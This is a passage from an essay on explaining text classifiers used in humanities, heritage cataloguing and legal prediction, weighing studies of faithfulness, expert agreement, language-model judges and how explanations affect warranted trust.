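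The question is a good one, but the two lists exaggerate the difference because they measure different things. The linear classifier's weights show which words distinguish a class from the others. The naive Bayes values are the logarithms of how often each word occurs within one class, so common words rank highly whether or not they distinguish that class. "Thy" has a value of −5.467 for ballads and −3.224 for prayers. Since $e^{-3.224+5.467} \approx 9.4$, it is about nine times as frequent in prayers as in ballads, and it is more frequent in songs too. "Thy" is therefore evidence *against* a ballad, but because it comes second on the list for ballads, a literary scholar could easily mistake it for evidence of one.

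The essay recommends that humanists choose classifiers for ease of inspection as well as accuracy. This affects even basic software choices. For example, one common tool saves memory by replacing words with numbers that can't be directly converted back. A classifier built with it may be just as accurate, but its users can't look up which words had the largest weights.

### Contentious words in museum and archive catalogues

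Librarians, archivists and curators can also use text classifiers to find catalogue descriptions written in language that people now consider offensive or biased. Their catalogues may contain millions of descriptions from several centuries, too many for staff to reread.

*Don't Erase, Inform! Detecting and Contextualizing Harmful Language in Cultural Heritage Collections* (2025) describes a tool that searches catalogue records for harmful language. Affected communities, researchers and heritage professionals compiled its vocabulary of contentious terms, which defines the context in which each term is derogatory. A large language model helps decide whether a record uses a term in that sense. The tool keeps the term and adds information about why it is contentious. According to *Mapping gaps*, a later study that turns to explainable AI, the European heritage portal Europeana has integrated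 the tool.

The added information explains the word rather than the language model's decision, which may well be more useful to a cataloguer. She can read the note, look at the record and judge for herself whether the objection applies, the kind of checking Fok and Weld consider essential. She doesn't learn why the model labelled this particular use derogatory, but she may not need to. Members of affected communities also helped evaluate the system. The tool has processed over 7.9 million records, but that figure doesn't show how often the notes were right or changed a cataloguer's mind.

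Havens, Bach and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Capabilities and Limitations of Machine Learning for Identifying Bias*, went further in involving professionals. They trained classifiers to find gender-biased language in the catalogue of a Scottish archive, then held a workshop in which information and heritage professionals evaluated them. The participants saw bias as inevitable and dependent on context, whereas machine learning researchers usually treat it as a flaw to remove. The study found that the classifiers could broaden the professionals' understanding of bias in their collections, but could not identify it comprehensively or reliably. This somewhat supports the idea that a classifier can prompt new thoughts in an expert, but the main findings concern the classifiers themselves, so we can't credit the benefit to explanations.

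One of their examples shows why explaining these classifiers would be hard. The catalogue describes Dr Susan Binnie Anderson as "a young married woman with two small children" who struggled to continue her medical career. None of the words is derogatory, but a reader might object that the description treats marriage and motherhood as natural obstacles to a career and doesn't mention whether her husband faced the same difficulty. Others might see no bias.

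Highlighting can't show that a sentence about the husband is missing, because it only marks words that are in the text, such as "married" or "woman". An edited counterfactual might work better here. If the cataloguer changes "woman" to "man" and rereads the description, she may notice how odd it sounds, whatever the classifier's output.

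## Court cases: whether the classifier's grounds match legal reasoning

Studies of the European Court of Human Rights have found that the passages explanations pick out are mostly not the ones lawyers would choose. This is so even though a lawyer should find it easier than a philologist to compare a classifier's grounds with her own, because both she and the classifier start from the facts of the case. The mismatch is a problem for premise 3, although its cause is less clear.

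### Causes and justifications

A classifier that predicts legal outcomes learns from anything in the facts that tends to accompany a particular outcome. Suppose the Court has found a violation in 95% of its cases against one country and 70% of its cases against another. A classifier will make better predictions if it uses the countries' names. A faithful explanation should then report the name as a cause of the prediction, but the name doesn't justify the outcome, because the Court could not rule a trial unfair on the ground that it took place in the first country.

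In *Explainable NLLP*, Resck, Moreno-Vera and colleagues survey 40 papers on explanations for legal software. They draw a similar distinction between a "model explanation" and a "legal explanation", and found that the papers generally don't discuss what role an explanation is supposed to play.

Branting (2020), in *Explanation in Hybrid, Two-Stage Models of Legal Prediction*, argues that confusing the two can cause harm. Methods such as LIME, which explain a prediction after the fact, may mislead people about its basis, and in court this could raise a due process issue. For example, if a judge relied on a prediction and the explanation highlighted the length of detention, the losing side would argue about detention. If the classifier had actually based its prediction on the country's name, that side would never get to challenge the use of the name.

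Branting also argues, without testing it experimentally, that different users need different grounds. A law firm planning a case can benefit from knowing that certain judges or opposing firms are associated with certain outcomes, even though this has nothing to do with the merits. A judge has to justify every decision on its merits, whether or not software helped her. People who represent themselves need to know which facts would establish their claim, though Branting says that research on what they need is badly lacking.

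Data protection law seems to ask for something closer to the cause of a classifier's output. Staliūnaitė, Valvoda and Satoh (2024) note in *Comparative Study of Explainability Methods for Legal Outcome Prediction* that the EU's General Data Protection Regulation calls for "meaningful information about the logic involved". An accurate list of influential words might partly meet this requirement without giving a judge anything to put in a judgment.

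### Cases with the wrong labels

A classifier's grounds can also look wrong because mislabelled data trained it to answer a different question. Namazov and colleagues checked two earlier datasets of the Court's cases. In one from 2019, 5,263 cases had the label "no violation", but the label was correct for only 1,143 of them. Most of the others were inadmissible, meaning the Court had rejected them without deciding whether there was a violation. In some others the Court had found a violation, but its conclusion didn't contain the keywords that the dataset's creators had searched for. The other dataset, from 2021, had only 40 such errors among 1,045 cases.

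If a classifier is trained on the 2019 data, its explanation for a prediction of "no violation" might be that the applicant failed to use the domestic courts first. The classifier would have learned quite accurately which applications the Court refuses to examine, but a lawyer reading the explanation could conclude that it had learned human rights law incorrectly.

Namazov and colleagues built a new dataset to avoid these errors. They collected about 390,000 records from the Court's database and kept the 89,000 usable ones in English. They then used filters that a legal expert had helped design to remove inadmissible cases, cases the Court had struck out, and cases in which it found the same article both violated and not violated. This left 15,221 cases with a violation and 1,573 without. A classifier that always predicted "violation" would be right 91% of the time on this set, so they used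 1,573 cases of each kind for their experiments.

About 90% of applications to the Court are inadmissible, and the classifier's data included none of them. When a lawyer pastes in her client's complaint, a result of "violation" is therefore at best a prediction of what the Court would decide if it examined the complaint.

*From Dissonance to Insights* (Xu, Santosh and colleagues, 2023) points out that the Court's registrars write the statement of facts, choosing what to include and how to frame it. A lawyer's draft will probably be framed differently. If a classifier has learned to recognise how registrars describe a strong complaint, it may do worse on the lawyer's draft, and its explanations may highlight wording rather than events.

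### One lawyer marks passages, another judges them

Namazov and colleagues then tested whether lawyers find the extracted passages convincing. They had little earlier work to follow, so four legal experts first developed guidelines. The experts labelled three decisions independently, met to resolve their disagreements and revised the guidelines. They repeated this three times, with four, two and three more decisions, for a total of twelve.

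The guidelines ask two questions about the passages from a case. Do the passages, taken together, support the conclusion that there was a violation? And are they sufficient for a lawyer to infer the violation without more information? (The sufficiency score described earlier asks whether the passages are enough for the classifier, which is a different matter.)

The main test used ten cases, five on the right to a fair trial (Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights) and five on private and family life (Article 8). One lawyer, Expert A, knew that the Court had found a violation in each case, read the facts, and marked the passages that supported that finding. Two extraction methods, MaRC and ISR, selected passages from the same cases. Another lawyer, Expert B, then judged all 30 sets of passages without seeing the surrounding text.

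Expert B found that ISR's passages were neither supportive nor sufficient in nine of the ten cases. MaRC had scored far better on faithfulness, but its passages failed both tests in seven cases. Namazov and colleagues describe Expert A's passages as far more sufficient but give no count. Total length doesn't explain MaRC's failures, since it selected 168 passages with 5,183 tokens, compared with 91 passages and 3,959 tokens for Expert A. Expert A mostly marked whole paragraphs or long unbroken parts of them, which kept the order of events clear.

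#### Fragments at the paragraph breaks

The main complaint was that the machine's passages made no sense. In *Malayevy v. Russia*, a case about a flat in Moscow, ISR selected 25 fragments, such as "000 . 8 . on 28" and "the neighbours . 11 . on 5". Expert B called them random words.

The fragments aren't entirely random, however. More than half of the 25 contain the end of one paragraph, the number of the next and sometimes the start of a date. Eshuijs and colleagues warned that a full stop can accumulate the meaning of the sentence before it as a network processes a text. If that happened here, high scores on the punctuation could reflect the content of the preceding paragraph, which ISR then left out of the fragment. Nobody has tested this explanation, but if it is right, the classifier's grounds were better than its fragments suggest.

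In *Bul'ková v. Slovakia*, ISR came close to a real legal ground. One of its passages is about a conclusion that Slovakia's constitutional court reached on the applicant's right to a hearing, but it breaks off before giving the conclusion, which a lawyer would want to know. The next passage mentions a hearing "within a reasonable time".

Dates are also difficult to interpret. In a complaint about delay, the dates on which proceedings began and ended are the central evidence, but a date looks meaningless by itself, and Expert B dismissed some as irrelevant. A classifier that responds to dates might be measuring the length of the proceedings or only detecting that the text contains many dates, and a list of fragments can't show which.

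The presentation also put the machine's passages at a disadvantage. They were in lower case, with spaces around the punctuation and placeholders for apostrophes, while Expert A's were in ordinary prose. Expert B could easily recognise the human passages, which may have affected the verdicts. A fairer test would extend each machine passage to complete sentences and restore the original formatting. If Expert B still found the passages unconvincing, the problem would more likely be the text the classifier used.

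#### How much ten cases can show

With only ten cases, a failure rate of seven in ten is compatible with a true rate of about 40% to 90%. The results for MaRC and ISR differ by two cases. One lawyer made all the assessments, and another might have been more lenient.

Results from the training phase suggest that Expert B wasn't unusually harsh. All four experts judged individual passages from five other cases, and the majority found that only 13 of MaRC's 159 passages and 8 of ISR's 170 supported a violation. The comparison is imperfect because this was a different task with an earlier version of the study, and even a good passage may prove little on its own.

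### Language models as judges

Expert judgment is expensive, and even this small study cost thousands of euros. Namazov and colleagues therefore asked three language models (Llama 3.1, Mixtral and Gemma 2) to judge the same 30 sets of passages. They compared the answers with Expert B's using Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of items on which two judges agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

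Llama scored highest, with 0.40 on sufficiency and 0.29 on support. But the 95% interval for the 0.40 runs from 0.05 to 0.71, so its true score could be near zero or fairly high. Gemma scored −0.03 and −0.23. In another version, the models first received four of Expert B's verdicts on similar cases, with the comments rewritten in more formal language. On sufficiency, the models then agreed more with one another (0.48 to 0.87) than with Expert B (0.19 to 0.27).

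The models often agreed with each other where the lawyer disagreed. Without Expert B's verdicts, a researcher might have taken that agreement as a sign that the models were right. This is a good reason not to check language models only against each other.

The models can also agree with a lawyer for different reasons. Expert B rejected the fragments from *Malayevy* because they were incomprehensible. Gemma rejected them too, but at first because it interpreted them as a coherent account of a property dispute rather than an interference with family life. All three models are now old, so these results are weak evidence of how current ones would perform.

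### The paragraphs that the Court cited

The explanations can also be tested against what the Court used. Staliūnaitė and colleagues trained a classifier to choose among three outcomes for each article of the Convention: the applicant didn't claim a violation, claimed one and won, or claimed one and lost. They scored each paragraph of the facts with integrated gradients, and with a contrastive method that masks one paragraph at a time and measures how this affects the choice between two outcomes. Then they compared the scores with which paragraphs the Court later referred to in its judgment.

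The correlations were between 0.003 and 0.094 in absolute value, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect match. Random scores reached 0.045. When the contrastive method compared "claimed and won" with "claimed and lost", the correlation was about −0.06.

These numbers are very low, but the standard of comparison is imperfect because a program found the cited paragraphs by matching references in the judgments, and a court may refer to a paragraph only for background. The classifier was also poor at the distinction that matters most to a lawyer, recognising only 87 of 842 claims that failed. For 580 of the others, it predicted that nobody had made the claim. We shouldn't expect a classifier that so rarely gets this outcome right to have sensible legal grounds for its predictions.

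One of its successes shows how hard such explanations are to use. A father had complained to the Court about a long dispute over access to his daughter. The Court found a violation of his right to family life but not of his right to a fair trial, and the classifier correctly predicted that the fair-trial claim would fail. The contrastive method's top-ranked paragraph described how a local court had dismissed one of his requests because he hadn't submitted the required documents. The Court had cited this paragraph too, and it helps explain why the claim failed. But the next paragraph in the ranking described the mother's refusal to cooperate with supervised meetings, which Staliūnaitė and colleagues read as a point in the father's favour. Integrated gradients ranked a different paragraph higher, one that mentioned how pleased the child had been to see him. All three paragraphs are relevant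 to the dispute, but together they don't form an argument for the predicted outcome.

#### Erasing legal concepts

Staliūnaitė and colleagues also tested the classifier with concept erasure, which doesn't depend on highlighting. This method changes the numbers a network uses to represent a text so that a linear formula can no longer detect a chosen concept. If the classifier relied on that concept, its predictions should get worse. They separately erased each of 20 concepts that experts use to analyse fair-trial cases, such as "Reasonable Time" and "Presumption of Innocence", and each of seven types of legal argument.

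The predictions didn't get significantly worse, and sometimes they improved. Staliūnaitė and colleagues conclude that such classifiers are not reliably grounded in legal reasoning.

The result is suggestive but has two weaknesses. First, "insignificant" here means only that the change could be due to chance, and the largest drop, from 0.39 to 0.13 in the F1 for failed claims, isn't small. Second, five of the seven argument types produced exactly the same 0.13, so the drop may have more to do with the cases in that test than with any particular concept.

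The other weakness is that many concepts were hardly detectable even before the erasure. For 11 of the 20 fair-trial concepts, the formula meant to detect the concept had an F1 of 0 on the test cases. Erasing something that the formula couldn't find is unlikely to change much. The failure to detect these concepts would support the researchers' conclusion if the network never represented them, but not if it represented them in a way that a linear formula can't detect.

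### How far lawyers disagree with one another

All these tests assume that there is a right set of grounds to compare with. Xu and colleagues checked this assumption by asking two experts in human rights law to mark the same 40 cases. Many cases involved more than one article, so the experts marked 76 case-article pairs. Unlike Expert A, they weren't told the outcome. They predicted it and highlighted the text that made a violation more or less likely.

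Their average kappa, word by word, was 0.24. It ranged from −0.03 to 0.56, and only 13 of the 76 pairs were above 0.4.

A rough calculation shows what 0.24 means. The average case had 2,764 words, of which one expert marked 485 and the other 373. If they had marked words at random, they would have had about 65 in common. A kappa of 0.24 corresponds to about 153. So even the expert who marked less shared only about 40% of her words with her colleague. (The researchers left out very common words such as "the", so the real numbers are somewhat different.)

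Xu and colleagues then compared the experts' markings with integrated-gradients scores from six classifiers. The average kappa was about 0.12 with the first expert and between 0.09 and 0.10 with the second. In the same example, a classifier that marked 373 words with a kappa of 0.12 would share about 109 of them with the first expert, which is more than expected by chance but clearly fewer than the other lawyer would share.

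Some of the experts' disagreement came from how the researchers posed the question. Article 6 covers many rights, and the instructions didn't tell the experts which of them the applicant had invoked. Agreement on Article 6 was 0.15, compared with 0.26 on other articles. Agreement was lowest, at 0.09, for secondary allegations that the Court's database had omitted and the researchers had added by hand, compared with 0.28 for the other allegations. It also fell as the statement of facts got longer.

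The two experts agreed more on cases that had divided the Court (0.34) than on unanimous ones (0.22), the opposite of what one might expect. Xu and colleagues suggest that later case law may have settled the questions that once divided the judges. It is also possible that everyone can see which facts matter in a divided case, and that the judges disagreed about what follows from them.

Two lawyers can mark the same words for different reasons. Both may highlight "four years", one because the detention was long and the other because the government had explained the delay. A classifier can likewise mark the same words as a lawyer for a different reason, so agreement over passages is a rather weak test of whether it follows legal reasoning. That makes the low scores more worrying.

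### What a mismatch can mean

If the highlighted passages don't match a lawyer's own grounds, she might conclude that the explanation misrepresents what the classifier used, that the classifier used the wrong grounds, or that the case allows several reasonable sets of grounds, including hers.

She can't tell from the highlighting alone which is true, but changing the text can help. Suppose she thinks a case depends on four years of detention without a hearing. She can shorten the detention to two days wherever the text mentions it and run the classifier again. She can also change something with no legal importance, such as the name of the town, and ask a colleague to mark the original facts independently. The table shows the expected results in the simplest situations.

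| Reason for the mismatch | Changing the decisive fact | Changing an irrelevant detail | The colleague's passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor explanation | changes the prediction | makes no difference | match hers |
| Wrong grounds | makes no difference | may change the prediction | match hers |
| Several reasonable sets of grounds | may or may not change it | makes no difference | differ from hers |

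Real cases can combine all three. If a text has several grounds, each sufficient on its own, a classifier that works properly might keep its prediction when she changes only one. She would then have to change each ground separately and also all of them together. Repeating the test on many cases would be better, because any single edit may have an unusual effect.

None of the studies above ran all these checks, so their results fit more than one explanation. Disagreement among lawyers explains some of the mismatch, but probably not all of it, since the two experts agreed with each other about twice as much as the classifiers agreed with either expert.

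The explanations may well be poor. Xu and colleagues and Staliūnaitė and colleagues both used integrated gradients, which did about as well as random scores when Namazov and colleagues tested its faithfulness on the Court's cases. If the scores hardly reflect what influenced a classifier's decision, we can learn very little about the classifier from their low correlation with legal grounds. MaRC did better on that test, but the passages it highlighted were often broken into pieces.

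Independent evidence also suggests that the classifiers use the wrong grounds. Xu and colleagues cite earlier work by Santosh and colleagues, who found that classifiers of the Court's cases rely on superficial cues unless researchers take steps to prevent it. When Xu and colleagues gave their classifiers the text of the relevant article, the average F1 across articles rose from about 0.76 to 0.81, but agreement with the experts about what was important barely changed. Despite its weaknesses, the concept-erasure test also suggests reliance on legally irrelevant cues. I think these classifiers probably do use some such cues, but the studies can't show how much of the mismatch this accounts for.

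### When a mismatch is useful

A faithful explanation can help an expert by showing that the classifier's grounds don't match legal reasoning. Suppose a classifier predicts a violation mainly because the facts mention "enforcement proceedings". A lawyer knows that those words aren't a legal ground for finding a violation. She may also know that such cases often succeed because the authorities take years to enforce a judgment, and that in this case her own client caused the delay. The explanation then gives her a reason to think the prediction is too optimistic. A neater explanation in legal language might have hidden the classifier's reliance on those words.

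She has also learned not to use the highlighted passage in her argument. Odd grounds may also help the researchers who built the classifier by revealing an error in the data, as the word "pdf" did for the early English ballads.

This requires the lawyer to understand the cue well enough to see when it will fail. She can reason about "enforcement proceedings" but not about "000 . 8 . on 28".

A mismatch also has to be evidence of an error (premise 4). The classifier that Namazov and colleagues used gets roughly three quarters of cases right, yet in their small sample, Expert B rejected MaRC's passages in seven of ten cases and ISR's in nine. If that pattern is general, most correct predictions come with unconvincing passages, so an unconvincing passage is only weak evidence of an error. The Court had found a violation in all ten cases, so the study couldn't show whether the passages look worse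 when the classifier wrongly predicts a violation.

### Asking lawyers to rate explanations

*Explainable artificial intelligence, lawyer's perspective* (Górski and Ramakrishna, 2021) applied Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP to a classifier of legal texts and had legal professionals judge the explanations' accuracy. It also asked them what qualities they would want in an explainable legal system, as a pilot for a larger study. *Towards Grad-CAM Based Explainability in a Legal Text Processing Pipeline* (Ramakrishna, Górski and Nowosielski, 2021) adapted Grad-CAM, an image-processing technique, to legal texts.

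Asking people who might use such a system was sensible, but "accuracy" is ambiguous here because lawyers can't see inside the classifier. They can judge whether the highlighted words are legally relevant (plausibility), but not whether those words affected the prediction. If a classifier relied on bad grounds, lawyers would give a low rating to a method that correctly identified those grounds and a high rating to one that highlighted legally relevant words regardless of what the classifier used.

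#### Written reasons in Vichara

Written reasons add to this difficulty. *Vichara* (Nair and Anish, 2026) describes a system that predicts whether an Indian appeal court granted an appeal, then uses a language model to write an explanation. The explanation has the sections a lawyer would expect: the facts, the legal issues, the applicable law, the reasoning and the conclusion.

Three practising advocates, each with seven or eight years of experience, rated 25 explanations from each of four language models on a scale from 1 to 5. "Linking" is how well the explanation connects the facts to the predicted outcome. The accuracy figures are for predictions on the larger of two datasets (3,044 cases).

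| Language model | Accuracy | Clarity | Linking | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 81.6% | 4.57 | 4.96 | 4.37 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 76.9% | 3.43 | 3.77 | 3.29 |
| Qwen 2.5 (7B) | 71.7% | 3.44 | 3.29 | 3.33 |
| Mistral (7B) | 69.4% | 4.11 | 4.44 | 3.85 |

The advocates rated GPT-4o mini's explanations very highly and agreed with one another fairly closely, with kappas between 0.63 and 0.70. Expert B judged the extracted passages much less favourably. This suggests that lawyers find it easier to work with an orderly legal argument than with fragments.

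But the ratings don't show that the explanations gave the real grounds of the predictions, and Nair and Anish report no test of faithfulness. The system's task was also much easier than forecasting a ruling. It reads the case document, including sentences in which the court states its reasoning and ruling, then summarises the ruling and compares it with what the appellant wanted. An explanation that restates the judge's reasons will resemble legal reasoning. Our lawyer has to decide whether to bring a case before there is a judgment for the system to read.

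The ratings are also a poor guide to accuracy. Mistral made the most errors, but its explanations had the second-highest ratings in all three categories.

GPT-4o mini averaged 4.96 for linking, which means that the three advocates together deducted only about three points across 75 ratings. Yet if its 25 explanations were typical, about five of them defended the wrong outcome. The advocates must have thought that most of the wrong outcomes followed from the facts nearly as well as the right ones. That isn't quite a mistake, because under the guidelines they were rating whether the explanation supported the predicted outcome, not whether the outcome was correct. But it suggests that a language model can write a good legal argument for either outcome, in which case a lawyer can't tell from the quality of the argument that a prediction is wrong.

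### Predicting the legal elements first

Branting instead proposes making the classifier use legal concepts. His design first predicts from the text whether certain facts are present, then predicts the decision from those facts alone. He also mentions that one attempt to highlight important passages with attention weights proved ineffective. A later section describes that experiment.

His example is a dispute over an internet domain name. To win, the trademark owner must show, among other things, that the domain name is identical or confusingly similar to the mark. The first stage checks facts such as whether the domain name includes the whole trademark or adds an insulting word to it. One such system had 46 of these factual features and a separate model to predict each. The second stage can then be simple enough for people to follow.

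This brings the cause of a prediction closer to its justification, because the second stage has access only to the listed facts. It also gives litigants counterfactuals they can act on. If a claim looks weak, the system can show that the complaint doesn't allege that the domain name contains the trademark, and the trademark owner can add this if it is true.

The design requires experts to define the facts and label examples of them, which is easier for domain name disputes than for cases about the right to a fair trial. One way of finding such facts also requires published decisions that include the reasoning. If the outcome partly depends on something that isn't on the list of facts, the predictions will be less accurate.

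The first stage is still opaque. It might report that a domain name contains the trademark only because it has learned that a certain company usually claims this in its complaints. But the lawyer can catch that error without an explanation, by reading the domain name.

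## Trust: when explanations raise confidence, and when that is warranted

Most predictions are harder to check than whether a domain name contains a trademark. When experts can't check a prediction, they have to decide how far to trust it, and researchers often ask whether explanations raise that trust. Trust ratings are easy to collect, so many studies use them, including one on legal summaries in the next section. A rise in these ratings is an improvement only if the predictions are reliable enough to justify it.

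### What an average rating hides

Trust here means the confidence a person reports, for example on a scale from 1 to 5. An explanation makes trust better warranted if it raises confidence in correct predictions and lowers confidence in wrong ones. Trust differs from reliance, as Mehrotra, van Delden and colleagues (2025) point out in *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system*, a study of police work. Reliance means acting on the system's advice, and a lawyer who is short of time may do so even if she doesn't much trust the prediction.

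Suppose the philologist with the Petrarch classifier rates her confidence in each of its 100 predictions, of which 80 are right and 20 wrong. The table shows her average ratings without explanations and with three invented kinds of explanation.

| Explanation | 80 right predictions | 20 wrong predictions | All 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| A | 3.75 | 2.00 | 3.40 |
| B | 3.40 | 3.40 | 3.40 |
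| C | 3.25 | 4.00 | 3.40 |

All three explanations raise her average confidence by 0.40, but only A helps her tell right predictions from wrong ones. B makes her more confident in every prediction, and C makes her most confident where the classifier is wrong. A researcher who looked only at the last column couldn't distinguish them. This problem gets worse as the classifier gets more accurate, because wrong predictions then have less weight in the average. With C, a full extra point of confidence in the wrong predictions adds only 0.20 to the average.

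Measures of behaviour can have the same defect. Mehrotra and colleagues took four measures of "appropriate" or "calibrated" trust from earlier research. One counts how often people follow correct recommendations and reject wrong ones. Two others count how often people end up agreeing with the system and how often they switch from their own answer to the system's, whether or not the system is right. An explanation like C could score well on these two measures.

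Some studies instead examine trust in a whole classifier, for example whether people think a court should use it. Whether that trust is warranted depends on the grounds for the classifier's predictions as well as their accuracy.

### One lease dispute and 138 lawyers, judges and students

During the Covid-19 lockdowns, many Italian businesses struggled to pay their rent, and judges often reduced it on grounds of fairness. *Artificial Intelligence and Renegotiation of Commercial Lease Contracts Affected by Pandemic-Related Contingencies* (Parton, D'Ovidio and colleagues, 2022) describes A.I.A.Co., a program that suggests to the judge how large the reduction should be. It predicts a percentage from a table of coded facts, such as the monthly rent and the share of income the tenant lost, so it isn't a text classifier. The researchers planned to add a program that would extract these facts from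 the parties' written submissions, but they hadn't built it yet.

Researchers trained A.I.A.Co. on invented cases. They generated 600 combinations of 25 facts, wrote each one up as a short court document, and asked 30 judges what reduction they would order, which produced 557 answers. The final model used 21 of the facts, and its predictions differed from the judges' answers by about 11 percentage points on average.

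Then 138 people with legal backgrounds, about two thirds of them judges, lawyers or legal scholars, took part in a survey. They all read the same invented dispute, saw the predicted reduction and said how far they agreed with it. Next they saw SHAP scores for the three most influential facts and rated their confidence in the prediction again. Finally, they saw three counterfactuals, each changing one of those facts. All ratings used a scale from 1 to 5.

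The judges' confidence rose markedly after they saw the SHAP scores, while that of some other groups hardly changed. Participants rated the usefulness of the counterfactuals at 3.72 on average, with judges at 4.25 and law students lowest at 3.50. Parton and colleagues had predicted that explanations would increase confidence, and they read these results as partly confirming this, most clearly for judges.

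The survey can't show whether the extra confidence was warranted, because everyone saw one case with one prediction and nobody had a wrong prediction to reject. It measured confidence in that prediction before and after an explanation, and any of explanations A, B and C in the table above could have produced the increase. A better test would show some of the judges a deliberately bad suggestion, such as a 5% reduction where most judges would order 40%, with its SHAP scores. If their confidence rose for that one too, the explanation would be doing harm.

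The study also had no control group, so the second rating may have risen because people had spent longer thinking about the case or could guess what the researchers hoped to find. The judges gave the highest ratings on every question, including those about how well the researchers had presented the dispute, where they averaged 4.37 compared with 3.62 overall. That gap of 0.75 is larger than the gap of 0.53 for the counterfactuals, so the judges' enthusiasm for counterfactuals may be part of their enthusiasm for the project. That enthusiasm is less likely to explain the rise in their confidence, which was measured by comparing their later ratings with their own earlier ones.

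### How to make people trust a bad classifier

Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020), in *How do I fool you?*, tried to raise trust in a classifier that its users would reject if they knew how it worked. The classifier used a table of 37 facts to predict whether a defendant in the United States would flee or commit another crime if released on bail. The researchers first asked 47 law students which facts such a classifier should use. The students most wanted it to consider previous time in jail and missed court dates, and most objected to it using race and gender.

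Lakkaraju and Bastani then built a classifier that used race and gender, which the students wanted left out, and ignored the two facts they wanted it to use. They made it out of if-then rules so that they could show some students exactly how it worked. They also generated three explanations, each a different set of if-then rules that nearly always gave the same output as the classifier.

Each of 41 students saw either the real rules or one of the explanations, chosen at random, and said whether they would trust the classifier enough to deploy it.

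| Rules shown | Mention race and gender | Mention jail and missed court dates | Same output as the classifier | Students who would deploy it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The real ones | yes | no | 100% | 9.1% |
| Explanation 1 | no | no | 97.3% | 70% |
| Explanation 2 | yes | yes | 98.9% | 10% |
| Explanation 3 | no | yes | 98.2% | 88% |

The classifier was the same in every row. Each group had only about ten students, so the exact percentages are imprecise, but the difference between 9.1% and 88% is much too large to be due to chance. The researchers had even warned the students that the explanations described correlations rather than causes.

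Such explanations are possible because other facts can stand in for race and gender. Lakkaraju and Bastani prove this with an extreme example. Let $x_1$ be a fact that people want the classifier to use and $x_2$ one that they object to. The classifier $B$ outputs 1 whenever $x_2 \geq 0$, and the explanation $E$ claims that it does so whenever $x_1 \geq 0$. They define the fidelity of an explanation as how often its output matches the classifier's:

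$$\text{fidelity} = 1 - P\bigl(E(x) \neq B(x)\bigr).$$

If $x_1$ and $x_2$ are equal for every defendant, the explanation has a fidelity of 1 even though it names the wrong fact. Fidelity in this sense is weaker than faithfulness, because two sets of rules can agree on every real case and still depend on different facts.

Similarly, if a classifier of court cases relied on the country's name, an explanation could reproduce most of its predictions using phrases common in cases against that country. The law students saw rules for the whole classifier rather than coloured words in a single text, so the effect might be smaller or larger with highlighting.

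Nearly all the students refused to deploy the classifier whenever race and gender appeared in the rules, even if the rules also included the facts they wanted. They judged reasonably, comparing the reported grounds with the ones their field accepts, as premise 3 requires. Premise 1 failed, because the reported grounds weren't the real ones. The remaining six students could explore the classifier with an interactive tool, for example by asking how it treated defendants of different races, and only one of them trusted it. Six people is a very small sample, but the result suggests that experts are harder to mislead when they can choose what to ask.

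#### True but useless details

An explanation can also raise unwarranted trust without containing anything false. In *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026) built a model that predicts that Black men will fail the US bar exam and everyone else will pass. Predicting that everyone will pass would be right 94.8% of the time, so the model's 93.7% accuracy is less impressive than it sounds.

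The participants were 83 crowdworkers, not legal experts. The model used a table of facts. Each participant reviewed eight candidates. One group saw each candidate's profile, the model's prediction and some basic information about the model, including the name of the prestigious university where computer scientists had supposedly developed it. A second group also saw statistics about the model's accuracy. The third group saw all this plus charts of the candidate's scores and short profiles of three similar candidates, with their real exam results.

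Average trust scores were 16.8, 20.1 and 25.3 for the three groups, though only the difference between the first and the third was statistically significant. People in the third group were also more satisfied with the explanation, and they followed 89.3% of the model's errors, compared with 75.3% in the other two groups. On a scale from 1 to 7, the first group rated the model's racial fairness at 3.9, while the other two groups both rated it at 4.8. In written answers, 12 of the 28 people in the first group noticed a possible problem with race or gender, more than in either of the other groups, but nobody in any group worked out the full rule.

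The study by Correll and colleagues is good evidence that irrelevant detail can make a prediction more persuasive, but weak evidence against feature attribution. They left out scores for the importance of each fact because those would have shown that the model relied on race and gender. If they had included the scores, trust would probably have fallen, as it did among the law students who saw race and gender in the rules.

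### When experts face wrong predictions

In *Interpretable Instance-Based Text Classification for Social Science Research Projects*, Löfström, Löfström and Johansson (2018) tested a real text classifier with real experts and included wrong predictions. The classifier sorted Swedish newspaper articles into "politics" and "social issues". They had only 178 articles, and the classifier labelled 74% of them correctly. They explained each prediction by highlighting the words with the largest deletion scores.

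Three of the six experts were senior media researchers who already knew the articles, and one of them had written the instructions that human coders used to classify the articles. The other three worked for a media company. All six experts read the same six articles. Two of the predictions were clearly right, and two were wrong although the classifier had given them a probability of over 80%. The classifier was uncertain about the last two articles, so the experts saw no prediction for those.

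According to the published summaries of their answers, the experts judged the right predictions correct in 10 of 12 cases. They judged the wrong ones correct in 7 of 12 cases and partly correct in one more. They therefore trusted the wrong predictions less, as they should have, but still accepted more than half of them.

In six of those seven cases, however, the same expert would have put the article wholly, probably or partly in the other class. One expert judged "politics" a correct prediction for an article they would have coded as "social issues". Perhaps the experts called a prediction "correct" when they could see why the classifier had made it. If so, the explanations made the predictions seem reasonable without always changing the experts' own decisions. A researcher who asked the experts only whether they accepted the prediction would have missed this difference.

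Löfström and colleagues conclude that explanations may persuade even experts that a wrong prediction is right. They present this as a suggestion for further research rather than proof, and that caution is justified because nobody saw the predictions without explanations. The experts might have agreed just as often if they had seen only a label and a probability of over 80%. It is also debatable how wrong the predictions were, since they were judged against the class that human coders had chosen, and the experts themselves disagreed about several of the articles. One expert found a text hard to classify because it was about a benefit to society but quoted a politician.

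The words in the explanations weren't especially persuasive either. When 24 non-experts sorted the 28 most influential words into the two classes, the majority disagreed with the classifier on six, including "Japan" and the Swedish word for "light", which the classifier treated as signs of politics. The experts also complained about irrelevant words but often accepted the prediction anyway.

#### Police officers and a simulated assistant

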